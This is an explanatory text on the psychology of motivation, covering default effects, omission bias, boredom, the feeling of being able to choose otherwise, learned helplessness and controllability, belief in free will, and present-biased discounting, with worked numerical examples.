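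In one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, students imagined running a firm that could move between an old building and a newer, better-placed one. Those whose firm was in the new building wanted an average rent cut of 22 per cent to move to the old one. Those whose firm was in the old building would pay a premium for the new one equivalent to a cut of only 10 per cent.

People keep the status quo even when they have no obvious loss to fear. *Inertia and loss aversion* (2006) describes loss aversion as the usual explanation for status quo bias, but argues that people may stay put because they have no clear reason to move. In one example, people imagined that they owned a quarter minted in Denver and could swap it for one minted in Philadelphia. Most kept the coin they had, although they would have lost nothing of value by swapping.

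Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to compare the three explanations across 58 datasets. Two people rated how much each default involved effort, advice or a sense of already owning the option. Default effects were larger when the ratings for advice or ownership were higher, but not when the ratings for effort were. The researchers urge caution because the ratings were rough and few of the experiments had made opting out difficult. There is fair evidence that advice matters and some evidence that ownership does, but this comparison did not properly test effort.

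### Harm by action and by inaction

People may also leave things alone because they expect to be blamed, or to blame themselves, if they act and things go wrong. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful acts worse than equally harmful inaction. Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron (1991) asked people about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. He knows the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing at dinner. In one version he recommends that dressing, and in another he says nothing when the opponent orders it. Most people thought recommending it was worse, even though his intention and the result were the same.

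Ilana Ritov and Baron found a similar pattern in 1990 when they asked people about vaccinating a child against a disease that would kill ten children in 10,000. Many people would accept the vaccine only if it killed far fewer than ten, and some would not accept any deaths. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) argued that the questions in such experiments were confusing and that few people show the bias when researchers ask more carefully. The evidence from moral judgements is firmer. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the tennis experiment and again found that people judged the action more harshly than inaction.

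Calling this a bias assumes that only consequences matter. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and in everyday life a person who does harm is more likely to have intended it than one who fails to prevent it.

Omission bias is easy to confuse with status quo bias, because doing nothing usually keeps things as they are. In 1992 Ritov and Baron separated the two with cases in which things would change unless someone stepped in. People still preferred inaction, so at least in those cases they were avoiding action rather than protecting the status quo.

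### How large are default effects?

Jachimowicz and colleagues found that people were on average 27 percentage points more likely to end up with an option when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in. Across all 58 results, including those measured on a continuous scale, such as amounts donated, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, but effects varied widely. Forty-six results were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two were in the opposite direction. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and probably smaller for environmental choices.

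These averages could be too high if researchers and journals tend not to publish experiments that find no effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and estimated that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. But they warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

The same problem caused a dispute in 2022 about nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that leave people free to choose among them. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, including defaults, and found an average effect of about 0.43 standard deviations. In a reply titled *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data with a method that allows for unpublished failures and estimated an effect of only 0.04.

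The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is too strong as a verdict on defaults. They found that nudges still varied a lot in how well they worked, and their evidence was inconclusive for the group that includes defaults. The pension results also come from company records, where a gap of 48 percentage points is unlikely to arise by chance. It seems likely that defaults can have large effects in some settings, but that the published average overstates the effect a new default will have.

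Even a large immediate effect may not last. James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues studied nine American pension plans in *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024). Employees often changed jobs, sometimes before they earned the right to keep all their employer's contributions, and many withdrew their savings when they left. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated that automatic enrolment raises saving by only about 0.6 per cent of income in the long run.

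Making contributions rise automatically each year added another 0.3 per cent of income. Only 40 per cent of the employees with this default accepted the increase on the first date it was due, and more opted out later. A default can determine what people do at first, but they have many later chances to undo it.

### What staying with a default reveals

It is tempting to conclude that people who accept whatever they are given have no real preference. But they may also trust whoever set the default, or find that switching costs more than it is worth. Changing the circumstances can help to separate these explanations, since each predicts something different:

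| Reason for staying | If switching became effortless | If someone they distrusted had set the default | If they had to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Most would stay | Most would stay | They would pick more or less arbitrarily |
| Trust | Most would stay | Many would leave | They would look for other advice |
| Cost of switching | Those who prefer another option would leave | Most would stay | They would pick what they prefer |

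*The Limits of Defaults* gives figures from an organ donation experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. When donating was the default, 82 per cent of people agreed to donate, compared with 42 per cent when it was not. So 42 per cent would donate and 18 per cent would refuse whatever the default, while the other 40 per cent would follow it. When people had to choose without a default, 79 per cent agreed to donate, which means that about 37 of every 40 people who would have followed the default said yes.

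This calculation assumes that the groups were alike and that no one deliberately defies a default. If it is roughly right, most people who followed defaults were not indifferent. Their answers went overwhelmingly one way, which would be odd if they were picking arbitrarily, even if, as an advocate of constructed preferences could argue, they formed a view only because someone asked.

Pension choices give a similar result. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues (2009) studied a company that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its plan. Enrolment was about 28 percentage points higher than when the company enrolled only those who asked. Many employees who would not have asked to join had apparently never decided against saving.

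The cost and effort of acting do not always explain inaction either. In *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk* (2011), Choi, Laibson and Brigitte Madrian studied American employees over 59½ who could withdraw their pension savings without penalty. Their employers matched part of their contributions, so they could contribute more, withdraw the money and keep the match. Even so, 36 per cent failed to claim the full match, giving up an average of 1.6 per cent of their pay. They are unlikely to have been indifferent to about $500 a year, and filling in a form takes little effort by comparison. Explaining the offer made little difference, so many may have meant to act and kept putting it off.

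Indifference seems more plausible for university staff who had to divide their pension contributions between shares and bonds. Samuelson and Zeckhauser report that only 28 per cent had ever changed the division, though members had been in the scheme for twelve years on average and could change it every year for free. Only one in three thought their original choice was informed, and a quarter called it a guess. New and long-standing members of the same age mostly chose similar divisions, so there was little sign that people were keeping the status quo despite preferring something else. They may not have had a definite preference.

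A long run of identical choices can also be uninformative. A colleague of Samuelson and Zeckhauser had a ham and cheese sandwich for lunch every working day until one day in 1968, when he ordered chicken salad. He had chicken salad every working day from then on. Samuelson and Zeckhauser did not know whether he had changed his mind, acted on a whim, or found that the diner was out of ham and discovered he liked chicken better.

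### Alone with nothing to do

People with no default option to accept and no task to do have to occupy themselves. In *Just Think* (2014), Timothy Wilson and colleagues tested how well people manage this by leaving them alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes without their phones. About half rated their enjoyment at or below the midpoint of the scale.

In one experiment, people felt a mild electric shock, and 42 of them said they would pay to avoid another. They then sat alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes, with a button they could press to shock themselves. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women pressed it at least once, and one man pressed it 190 times.

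Kieran Fox and colleagues (2014) objected that this does not show that people find thinking unpleasant. The other half of the ratings were above the midpoint, and some people may have pressed the button out of curiosity. Chantal Nederkoorn and colleagues (2016) reduced the problem of curiosity by giving people a shock button while they watched a dull, sad or neutral film. All the groups had the same reason to be curious, but those watching the dull film shocked themselves more.

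The milder finding, that people generally prefer doing something to just thinking, has held up well. Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues (2019) tested more than 2,500 people in 11 countries and found that, on average, they enjoyed a solitary activity such as reading more than thinking for pleasure, though the size of the difference varied between countries. People may also be too pessimistic about doing nothing. Aya Hatano and colleagues (2022) found that people enjoyed sitting and thinking more than they had predicted.

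People's minds drift even when they have something to do. Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert (2010) used a phone app to question 2,250 adults at random moments. In 47 per cent of answers, people were thinking about something other than what they were doing, and they were less happy at those times.

The 47 per cent figure depends heavily on how the question is asked. When Paul Seli and colleagues (2018) let people rate how engaged they were on a scale, estimates of mind-wandering ranged from about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the cutoff the researchers used. It is also unclear whether mind-wandering makes people unhappy. Killingsworth and Gilbert thought it did, because it tended to come before unhappiness. But Giulia Poerio and colleagues (2013) found that sadness tended to come before mind-wandering.

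A wandering mind can still be occupied with a person's goals. Benjamin Baird and colleagues (2011) interrupted people during an easy task to ask what they were thinking about. Their stray thoughts were more often about the future than the past, and many involved planning for personal goals. The novel-writer who stares out of the window for ten minutes may well be thinking about the book.

### Looking for an excuse to be busy

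Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang (2010) proposed that people dislike idleness but want a reason for being busy. They gave 98 students a 15-minute wait between two questionnaires. The students could hand in the first one nearby and wait there, or walk to a more distant collection point and back. Either way, they received a sweet.

When a nearby place and a distant one offered the same kind of sweet, 32 per cent of the students walked to the distant one. When the two places offered different kinds, 59 per cent did, although the students had no general preference for the distant kind. Those who walked also reported being happier afterwards. In a further experiment, people with no choice about whether to be busy were happier busy than idle.

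A trivial reason seems to have been enough to make people act, although the difference in sweets may also have made some curious. The experiments were small, and walking could lift people's mood for reasons other than avoiding idleness. Later work by Raymond Wu, Amanda Ferguson and Michael Inzlicht (2023) gives the idea some support. They repeatedly let people choose between mental work, such as adding numbers, and doing nothing. People tend to avoid mental work when the alternative is an easier task, but across the 12 studies they did not reliably avoid it when the alternative was doing nothing.

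### Boredom as a signal

Shane Bench and Heather Lench (2013) argued that boredom pushes people to look for a new goal when the current one is no longer rewarding. In a related account, Robert Kurzban and colleagues compared the value of what a person is doing with the value of the best alternative. A task feels tiresome when

value of continuing < value of the best alternative

so the same task can become more boring without changing at all, if something better turns up.

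Andriy Struk and colleagues (2020) left people to entertain themselves with their thoughts, some in an empty room and others in a room with a laptop and other diversions they were not allowed to use. Those surrounded by diversions were more bored, although they had no less to do. This is hard to explain if boredom is only a lack of stimulation.

Westgate and Wilson (2018) thought that comparison with alternatives does not fully explain boredom. In their account, people get bored when they cannot keep their attention on what they are doing, because it is too easy or too hard, or when it seems pointless to them. A man can be bored by an important lecture he cannot follow, even if there is nothing he would rather be doing. In that case, the remedy would be to make the lecture easier to follow rather than to look for another goal.

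Boredom may also push people towards almost any change, even a bad one. Bench and Lench (2019) found that bored people were more willing to seek out new experiences even when these were unpleasant, which fits the results with electric shocks. The novel-writer's boredom on her wet Sunday gives her a reason to get off the sofa, but not to choose the novel over the television. That choice depends on what comes to mind, how easy it is to start, and what she already wants.

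## How does the feeling that one could act otherwise affect motivation?

When the novel-writer considers whether to write or watch television on her wet Sunday, it seems to her that she could do either, although she will do only one. Some computer scientists think this sense of open options comes from the way people plan. Psychologists have studied whether it affects how hard people try. In their experiments, people and animals mostly try harder once they have learned that results depend on what they do. People's general beliefs about free will seem to matter much less.

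### Listing actions and picking one

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, described how a system can make choices even if it is deterministic, meaning that its state at each moment settles what it does next. One part of the system lists the available actions and predicts the result of each. Another part picks the action with the result it prefers. For two actions, a₁ and a₂, in a situation s, the rule is

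Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the actor prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise

where Result(a, s) is the situation the actor expects after taking action a.

McCarthy gives the example of greedy John, who always prefers to have more money. Action A₁ would leave him with $2 million and action A₂ with $1 million. The list of results alone is not enough to predict which action John will take, because it describes both futures in the same way. Adding the rule that he prefers more money implies that he will take A₁. The results in the list are only rough sketches of the future, but they are detailed enough for John to compare the two sums.

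On McCarthy's account, a system has this simple kind of free will only if it compares the results of different actions. Shah's noughts-and-crosses program that calculates its moves has it, but the one that looks them up does not. A person who blinks when a twig comes near her eye isn't exercising free will either, but she is when she weighs the risk of a scratched eye against the time she would save by cutting through the bushes.

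McCarthy proposed an experiment to test whether apes compare results. The ape moves a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf, and the prize bounces off six baffles before landing near the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. McCarthy thought it reasonable to conclude that an ape could predict the bounces if it practised on 32 arrangements and then got the other 32 right without further trial and error.

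### "I could if I wanted to"

*Possibility and Could-ness* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) explains the feeling of being able to act otherwise by comparing people with simple planning programs. Such a program searches for a route to a goal by labelling every state it has a route to as reachable. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley as reachable from San Jose. It also has to treat all its basic actions as reachable, or it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky thinks the brain applies a similar label, and that people experience it as the feeling that they could do something whenever they wanted.

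A contented man standing on a cliff could step off it if he wanted to, even if the state of his brain guarantees that he will not want to. Yudkowsky sees no contradiction here, because the first claim is about where an action would lead and the second is about which action the man will choose. The man still has to compare his options, because his choice depends on that comparison, and he does not know what he will do until he has finished.

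"Could" can also mean only that something has some chance of happening. Yudkowsky points out that "I could have a heart attack at any time" is quite different from "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to". When the novelist says she could write a page tonight, she means that it is up to her, but when she says her book could be a bestseller, she is talking about luck at least as much as her own ability.

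McCarthy (2000) had earlier defined "can" more exactly. Suppose we disconnect a machine's outputs from the rest of the world and send any signals we like in their place. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of signals would bring it about, even if the machine would never have sent them. A machine may therefore be one that can do something but won't.

Whether a person can do something depends on which part of him we imagine controlling. If we control a man's joints, he can jump over a building, because some movement of his joints would carry him over it. If we control only the nerve signals to his muscles, he can no longer do that, but he can ride a unicycle without having learned. If we control only his decisions, he cannot dial the president's secret number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy thought each of these meanings of "can" was useful in some circumstances.

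In the widest of these senses, anyone who can type can write a great novel, because some sequence of keystrokes would produce one. This doesn't reassure the novel-writer, who wants to know what would happen if she decided to write, given what she knows and how tired she is.

### Imagining an action one will not take

Anna Salamon, who has written about how to design artificial agents, asked what an agent is working out when it imagines an action it will not take. If a deterministic agent is going to choose A₁, then "what if I choose A₂?" is a question about something that cannot happen. Part of the answer is that the agent does not yet know that it will choose A₁. But it still has to decide which facts to hold fixed while it imagines A₂, and it isn't obvious how.

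The novel-writer, who has hardly ever written when tired, faces this problem when she plans her Tuesday evening. If she pictures a past evening when she wrote, she will picture herself rested and predict a good page. If she instead imagines herself still tired but deciding to write, she will predict a poor one. She needs the second prediction, because deciding to write will not make her less tired.

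She can also make a mistake by predicting her own choice too early. Suppose she reasons that she has watched television every Sunday this year, so she will watch it today and there's no point in thinking about the novel. She watches television, and her prediction comes true. But if she had predicted that she would write and acted on that, that prediction would have come true too. To choose well, she needs to work out which action would have the better result, and her past behaviour is relevant only as far as it helps her predict those results. If she treats it as having settled the question, she rules out writing before comparing it with television.

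### Acting without comparing

One objection to this account is that people rarely make such comparisons. They often act too quickly to have predicted several results, and only supply the alternatives and reasons when someone later asks why they acted. Experiments on choice blindness show how easily people can do this.

Even experts making serious decisions often consider only one option. In the 1980s, Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about decisions they had made at fires. In about four-fifths of the 156 decisions, the commander recognised the type of situation and knew what to do without comparing alternatives. Commanders sometimes imagined how their plan would unfold and changed it if they foresaw a problem, so they could still think about results while considering only one plan.

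McCarthy conceded much of this. He thought that a lot of human action, and almost all animal action, is a direct reaction to the present situation. Comparing results is often too slow, and one purpose of practice is to replace it with an automatic response. He probably underestimated animals, since devaluation tests suggest that rats sometimes take results into account. His theory describes only what happens when people compare results, not how often they do, and the text-message study of daily habits suggests that it may be a minority of the time.

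An option that someone does not consider can still affect her motivation. A woman who walks to work without thinking about it may enjoy the walk less if her employer orders her to walk. The explanation may require only that she would have noticed other options if she had looked.

### Does deliberating require open options?

Peter van Inwagen argued in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that people cannot deliberate about doing something unless they believe they can do it. He imagined a man in a room with two doors who believes one is locked but doesn't know which. The man can wonder which handle to try, but van Inwagen thought he could not deliberate about which door to leave by. If van Inwagen is right, someone who believes that the past determines everything she does contradicts herself whenever she deliberates about what to do.

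Tomis Kapitan (1986) agreed that people who deliberate take their options to be open, but he thought this required only that their existing beliefs don't settle what they will do. A woman who believes in determinism can easily meet this condition when choosing dinner. She thinks that something has settled her choice, but she does not know what she will choose.

Dana Nelkin shifted the focus from the options to the deliberation. On her view, a person who deliberates must see her deliberation as explaining what she then does, which does not require her to think that she could have done something else in exactly the same circumstances.

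Derk Pereboom (2008), who is sceptical about free will, combined similar ideas. He argued that someone choosing rationally between two actions cannot already be certain which she will do, and must believe that if she judged one of them to be best, she would normally do it as a result. This second condition explains van Inwagen's example. The man might decide that the left door is best but be unable to leave by it because it is locked. His problem is that he doubts his decision will work, and he would doubt this whether or not he believed in determinism.

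Pereboom's account is more plausible, because committed determinists seem to make everyday plans as well as anyone else. On his account, the belief people need to deliberate is also an ordinary one, that their decisions have effects.

The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that anyone who explains behaviour by citing an agent's goals must also assume that the agent had alternatives. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter could choose between several parties, evaluated them and picked one on that basis. This is a claim about what makes a good explanation, so it does not show that the voter felt free. List also allows the evaluation to be fast and instinctive, which makes his claim easier to accept but means that we can infer little from it about what went through the voter's mind.

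To find out what the feeling is like, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues (2004) asked people to think of a difficult decision after which they had thought "I could have chosen otherwise", and to pick the answer closest to what they had meant. About six in ten meant that they could have done so only if something had been different, such as the considerations that came to mind. About a third meant that they could have done so even if everything had been exactly the same.

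Oisín Deery, Matt Bedke and Shaun Nichols (2013) got a different result. They explained determinism to people and asked whether it was consistent with their experience of being able to choose either option. People tended to say it was not, for both real and imagined decisions. They did not say the same about not knowing what they would do, so they probably weren't confusing an open choice with an unknown one.

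The two studies may have reached different results because they asked different questions. People may also be describing a theory of choice rather than an experience, since it is hard to see how anyone could feel whether a decision would have gone the same way twice. At most, the studies show that people disagree about what their sense of freedom involves, not that people who hold one view are more motivated than those who hold the other.

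### Shocks that animals can and cannot stop

The best evidence that control affects motivation began with an accidental finding at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1960s. Researchers had given dogs a series of unavoidable shocks. When they later put the dogs in a box where jumping over a low barrier would end the shock, most failed to learn to escape.

In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier designed an experiment to find out whether this was because of the shocks or because the dogs had been unable to stop them (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023, *From helplessness to controllability*). Dogs in one group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each of them was paired with a dog in a second group that received the same shocks but could not end them, because they stopped when its partner pressed the panel. A third group received no shocks. In the box with the barrier, the dogs that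 had been able to end the shocks learned to escape as well as those that had received none, but the dogs that had been unable to end them did not. Because the paired dogs had received identical shocks, only control could explain the difference.

Seligman and Maier measured control by comparing two probabilities:

control = P(result if the animal acts) − P(result if it does not)

Suppose a dog's shock ends within five seconds 90 per cent of the time when it presses the panel and 10 per cent of the time when it does not. The difference is 80 percentage points, so pressing gives the dog a lot of control. If its partner's shock ends within five seconds half the time whether or not the partner presses, the difference is zero. If the partner tracked only how often relief followed a press, it might conclude that pressing worked half the time. To discover that pressing made no difference, it would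 also have to track how often relief came without a press.

Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs without control had learned that nothing they did mattered, and had then stopped trying. They called this learned helplessness. But the passivity usually disappeared within two or three days, and it is not clear why dogs that had learned their actions were useless would forget so soon.

About fifty years later, Maier and Seligman (2016) wrote in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* that their original theory "got it backwards". They now think that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged shock, and that animals that can control the shock learn that they can. Passivity is therefore a default behaviour. Like the Pavlovian tendency to freeze at a threat, it does not require the animal to conclude anything about its chances.

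The change of mind came from experiments in which rats could end shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. Prolonged shock strongly activates a group of brainstem cells that release serotonin, and this makes the rats fearful and passive for a few days. When a rat detects that turning the wheel ends the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, inhibits those cells.

Maier's laboratory then tested the effects of having control and detecting it separately. When the researchers switched off the prefrontal region in rats with a working wheel, the rats learned to turn the wheel as well as before, but afterwards they were as passive as rats that had had no control. When they used a drug to activate the region in rats whose wheels did nothing, those rats later escaped normally. Activity in this region during the shocks therefore protected the rats, whether or not they had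 control.

The protection also lasts. Young rats that had been able to stop shocks coped better with inescapable ones 56 days later. In another experiment, rats that had experienced control a week earlier held on to a warm spot on a cold floor for longer when competing with other rats. Rats that had received no shocks did no better than those that had received inescapable ones, so control had made the first group more persistent rather than only sparing them harm.

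Baratta and colleagues report that rats with control still have as large a rise in stress hormones as rats without it, and lose as much of their taste for sugar. Most of the experiments used males, and control did not protect female rats, even though they learned to turn the wheel just as well. The females seemed to be learning by habit. When the researchers blocked some of the effects of dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, the females shifted towards goal-directed learning and gained the protection. This suggests that control protects an animal only if it learns that its action produces the relief.

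Baratta and colleagues conclude that therapy for depression should aim at better thinking rather than better habits. This goes well beyond the evidence from rats. In a trial with 440 depressed adults, David Richards and colleagues (2016) found that behavioural activation, which encourages people to do more of what they find rewarding, worked about as well as cognitive behavioural therapy. However, behavioural activation may work partly by showing people that their actions have effects.

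### Real control, perceived control and belief in free will

Real control, perceived control and belief in free will can vary separately, though people often treat them as the same thing. Real control is how controllable a situation actually is, and perceived control is how much control a person thinks she has over it. Belief in free will is the general opinion that people can choose what they do and are responsible for it.

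The novelist has control over whether she finishes a draft, even on days when she thinks she has none. After three rejections, she might wrongly conclude that practice won't improve her writing, while remaining sure that people have free will. Her sister might think free will is an illusion and still practise the piano every day, because she has noticed that she plays better when she does.

Experiments on people have found effects of control similar to those in dogs. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health*, a review, describes one in which some people could stop an unpleasant noise by pressing a button, while for others the button did nothing. When everyone later had a way to stop the noise, only the people whose button had worked tried to.

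That experiment changed both real and perceived control, whereas James Geer, Gerald Davison and Robert Gatchel (1970) changed only what people believed. They gave people a series of six-second shocks, then a series of three-second ones. They told half of the people that reacting quickly enough would shorten the shocks in the second series, although everyone received the shorter shocks anyway. Those who thought they were shortening the shocks showed fewer signs of stress in measurements of their sweating.

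David Glass and Jerome Singer found that people can benefit from control without using it. They played people bursts of loud noise and gave some of them a button that would stop it, but said they would rather people didn't press it. Few did. Afterwards, those who had been given the button made many more attempts at puzzles that, unknown to them, were impossible. They had heard just as much noise as the others, so the benefit seems to have come from knowing that they could stop it. Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to isolating the feeling that one could act otherwise.

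Persistence was no advantage to people trying to solve impossible puzzles, so whether perceived control helps depends partly on whether it is accurate. The zebrafish review cites research in which depressed people were more likely than others to think that a task of skill was a matter of chance. By contrast, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson (1979) found that depressed students accurately judged how little control they had over a light, while other students overestimated theirs. But Amelia Dev and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce this result with larger samples, so there is little reason to think that depressed people generally judge their own control more accurately.

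How people explain a failure also affects how much it discourages them. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, describe three ways these explanations differ. A person may blame herself or her circumstances, think the cause is permanent or temporary, and think it affects all of her life or only part of it. The novel-writer has little reason to try again if she decides that publishers rejected her book because she has no talent for anything, but if she decides that the opening chapter was slow, she can rewrite it. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso hypothesize that people could learn to see more of their lives as controllable, and that this might protect them from depression.

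### Being offered a choice

People and animals often prefer having a choice even when it gains them nothing. In experiments by A. Charles Catania, pigeons preferred a situation with two working keys to one with a single key, although they got the same food either way. McCarthy suggested that one situation is at least as free as another if a person can bring about, with a single action, everything she could bring about with a single action in the other. He thought people usually want more freedom in this sense, but sometimes give it up on purpose, as when they burn their bridges or make a vow.

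In 1966, Jack Brehm proposed that people resist when they think someone is taking a freedom away, which he called reactance. After Miami banned detergents containing phosphates, Michael Mazis and colleagues found that people there thought more highly of these detergents than people in Tampa, where they were still legal. Brehm's theory predicts this difference, though Miami residents may have had other reasons for their opinion, such as dislike of the replacements.

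Losing control makes people resist in some experiments and give up in others. Wortman and Brehm (1975) suggested that people do both in sequence. Those who expect to have control try harder when they first lose it, and become passive only after repeated failure. Someone who never expected control would become passive without trying harder first.

Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Robinson (2008) combined 41 studies of whether having a choice increases intrinsic motivation, the willingness to do something for its own sake. Researchers often measure this by how long people carry on with an activity once they are free to stop. On average, choice raised intrinsic motivation by about 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with a choice was more motivated than about 62 per cent of people without one. Choice also improved effort and performance, by a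 similar or smaller amount.

The benefits of choice were larger for children than for adults, and larger when people made two to four choices than when they made one or many. Rewarding people afterwards reduced the effect. Trivial choices, such as which colour of pen to use, had larger effects than choices about the task itself, so people weren't motivated only because they had picked a task that suited them better. A small choice may show people that someone respects their wishes, or may take little effort.

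Choice motivates some people more than others. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999) gave word puzzles to children aged seven to nine. In their free time, White American children spent longest on puzzles they had chosen themselves, while Asian American children spent longest on puzzles they believed their mothers had chosen. A child who shares her mother's aims may not see her mother's choice as a restriction. Iyengar and Lepper (2000) also reported that shoppers were less likely to buy jam from a display of 24 kinds than from one of six, but Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) later reviewed 50 experiments and found that adding options made almost no difference on average.

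Reminding people that they are free to refuse a request can make them more likely to agree to it. In 2000, Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual reported an experiment in which a man in a French shopping centre asked strangers for money for the bus. Only 10 per cent gave him some when he simply asked, compared with 47.5 per cent when he added that they were free to accept or refuse. Everyone was free to refuse in both cases, so the added words changed only how free people felt, or how polite the man seemed.

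Christopher Carpenter (2013) combined 42 studies of this technique, with more than 22,000 people, and found that it increased agreement in most settings. It worked less well when people did not have to decide immediately. The increase in the first experiment is almost certainly larger than one should normally expect, and it calls for extra caution because journals have since retracted some of Guéguen's papers on other subjects. The technique also gets people to do what someone else wants, so its success is weak evidence of how hard they would work towards a goal of their own.

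### Weakening belief in free will

If feeling free motivates people, reading that free will does not exist might change how they behave. Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler tested this in 2008. Some people read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will, and others read a passage from the same book on a different subject. The first group believed less in free will and cheated more on a test. Other researchers soon reported that similar texts made people less helpful, more aggressive and less likely to find life meaningful.

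Several teams then failed to reproduce important parts of this work. To find out why, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (2022). Texts, statements and videos against free will weakened belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations on average and strengthened belief in determinism by 0.17. The effect on belief in free will was more than twice as large in published experiments (0.51) as in unpublished ones (0.23), so the published experiments alone would give an overestimate.

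The researchers then pooled studies of helpful and antisocial behaviour, and separately those of cheating, conformity and punishment, to see whether weakening belief in free will had any further consequences. They found no good evidence that it did.

This could mean that belief in free will does not influence behaviour, but the experiments are a weak test of that. They changed people's belief only slightly, and the change may have been brief, since it was 0.38 standard deviations when researchers measured it straight away and 0.21 when they measured it after another task. Suppose that a full standard deviation of belief really changed cheating by 0.2 standard deviations. A text that moved belief by 0.29 would then change cheating by only

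0.29 × 0.2 ≈ 0.06

standard deviations. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting such a small difference, an experiment would need more than 4,000 people in each group. The null result is therefore good evidence that reading a few pages against free will does little to people, but not that a lifelong conviction would do equally little.

The texts may also have left perceived control unchanged. Genschow and colleagues distinguish belief in free will from self-efficacy, a person's judgement of whether she can carry out a particular task. Crick's passage gives the person writing a novel no reason to expect her work on the next chapter to turn out any worse. Even if it convinced her that her brain will determine what she does this evening, she would still have to decide whether to write.

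## How do people pursue long-term goals when their preferences shift?

Someone writing a novel decides on Sunday to work on it on Tuesday evening. When Tuesday comes she prefers to look at her phone, and on Wednesday morning she wishes she had written. Preferences can reverse like this simply because the options are closer in time. People manage these reversals by removing options in advance, making rules and plans, and refusing to reconsider a decision, but each method can also keep them going when they should stop.

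### How delay reverses a preference

A reward that is some way off is usually worth less to people than the same reward now. Psychologists often describe the loss with the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, k is how steeply the person discounts delay, and V is what the reward is worth to him at the moment. This is called hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose a man can have either £50 on day 30 or £100 on day 45, and his k is 0.2 per day. On day 0, the £100 is worth 100 / (1 + 0.2 × 45) = 10 to him. The other values follow in the same way:

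| Day on which he judges | £50 on day 30 | £100 on day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Day 20 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Day 30 | 50 | 25 |

He plans to wait for the £100, wavers on day 20, and takes the £50 on day 30. Neither sum has changed and he has learned nothing. On day 0, the £50 was 30 days away and the £100 was 45 days away, but on day 30 he can have the £50 immediately or wait 15 days for the £100. Few people discount money this steeply, but smaller values of k also produce reversals.

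Impatience alone does not cause preference reversals. Under exponential discounting, each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, so V = A × δᴰ, where δ is a number below 1. On every day up to day 30, the man therefore values the later option at 2 × δ¹⁵ times the earlier one. Whether he is patient or impatient, his preferences do not change merely because time passes, as Cheung (2024) explains.

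Economists more often use a simpler model, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which adds a single penalty, β, to everything that is not immediate:

value = u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where u₀ is what happens now and u₁, u₂ and so on are what happens in later periods. A person with β below 1 has a present bias. Suppose that an hour's writing costs the novel-writer 10 points of effort and gives her 12 points of satisfaction the next day, that β is 0.75, and that δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. On Sunday, Tuesday's effort and Wednesday's satisfaction are both in the future, so the session is worth 0.75 × (12 − 10) = 1.5 and she plans to write. On Tuesday the effort is immediate, the session is worth 0.75 × 12 − 10 = −1, and she picks up her phone.

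### How large is present bias?

In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) combined 86 studies and estimated the present-bias parameter β at 0.94 for money, after correcting for selective reporting, and 0.75 for other rewards. Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for things people consume. Their earlier analysis, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), found stronger present bias, with β at 0.87 for money after correction and 0.66 for other rewards.

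Money is a poor test of the model because someone who receives £50 today need not spend it today, whereas effort has to happen at a particular time. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) covers experiments in which people divide money or work between two dates. The average β, where 1 means no present bias, was about 0.98 or 0.99 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. But only nine of the studies used effort, and they showed signs of selective reporting. Two corrections for this gave 0.90 and 0.93, and a third gave 0.99.

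A newer paper, *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), found a larger effect. Online participants copied out strings of characters for pay over three consecutive days. They chose how much work to do that day and on later days, at various rates of pay, and predicted what they would choose when the later days came. They took on 14 per cent fewer tasks for the same day than for a future one, which implies a β of 0.70 to 0.79. They showed no bias over money on average, because about as many people favoured the future as favoured the present.

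People partly anticipated their bias. They predicted a gap of about three tasks between same-day and future work, but the actual gap was about four. Roughly three-quarters correctly predicted the direction of their bias.

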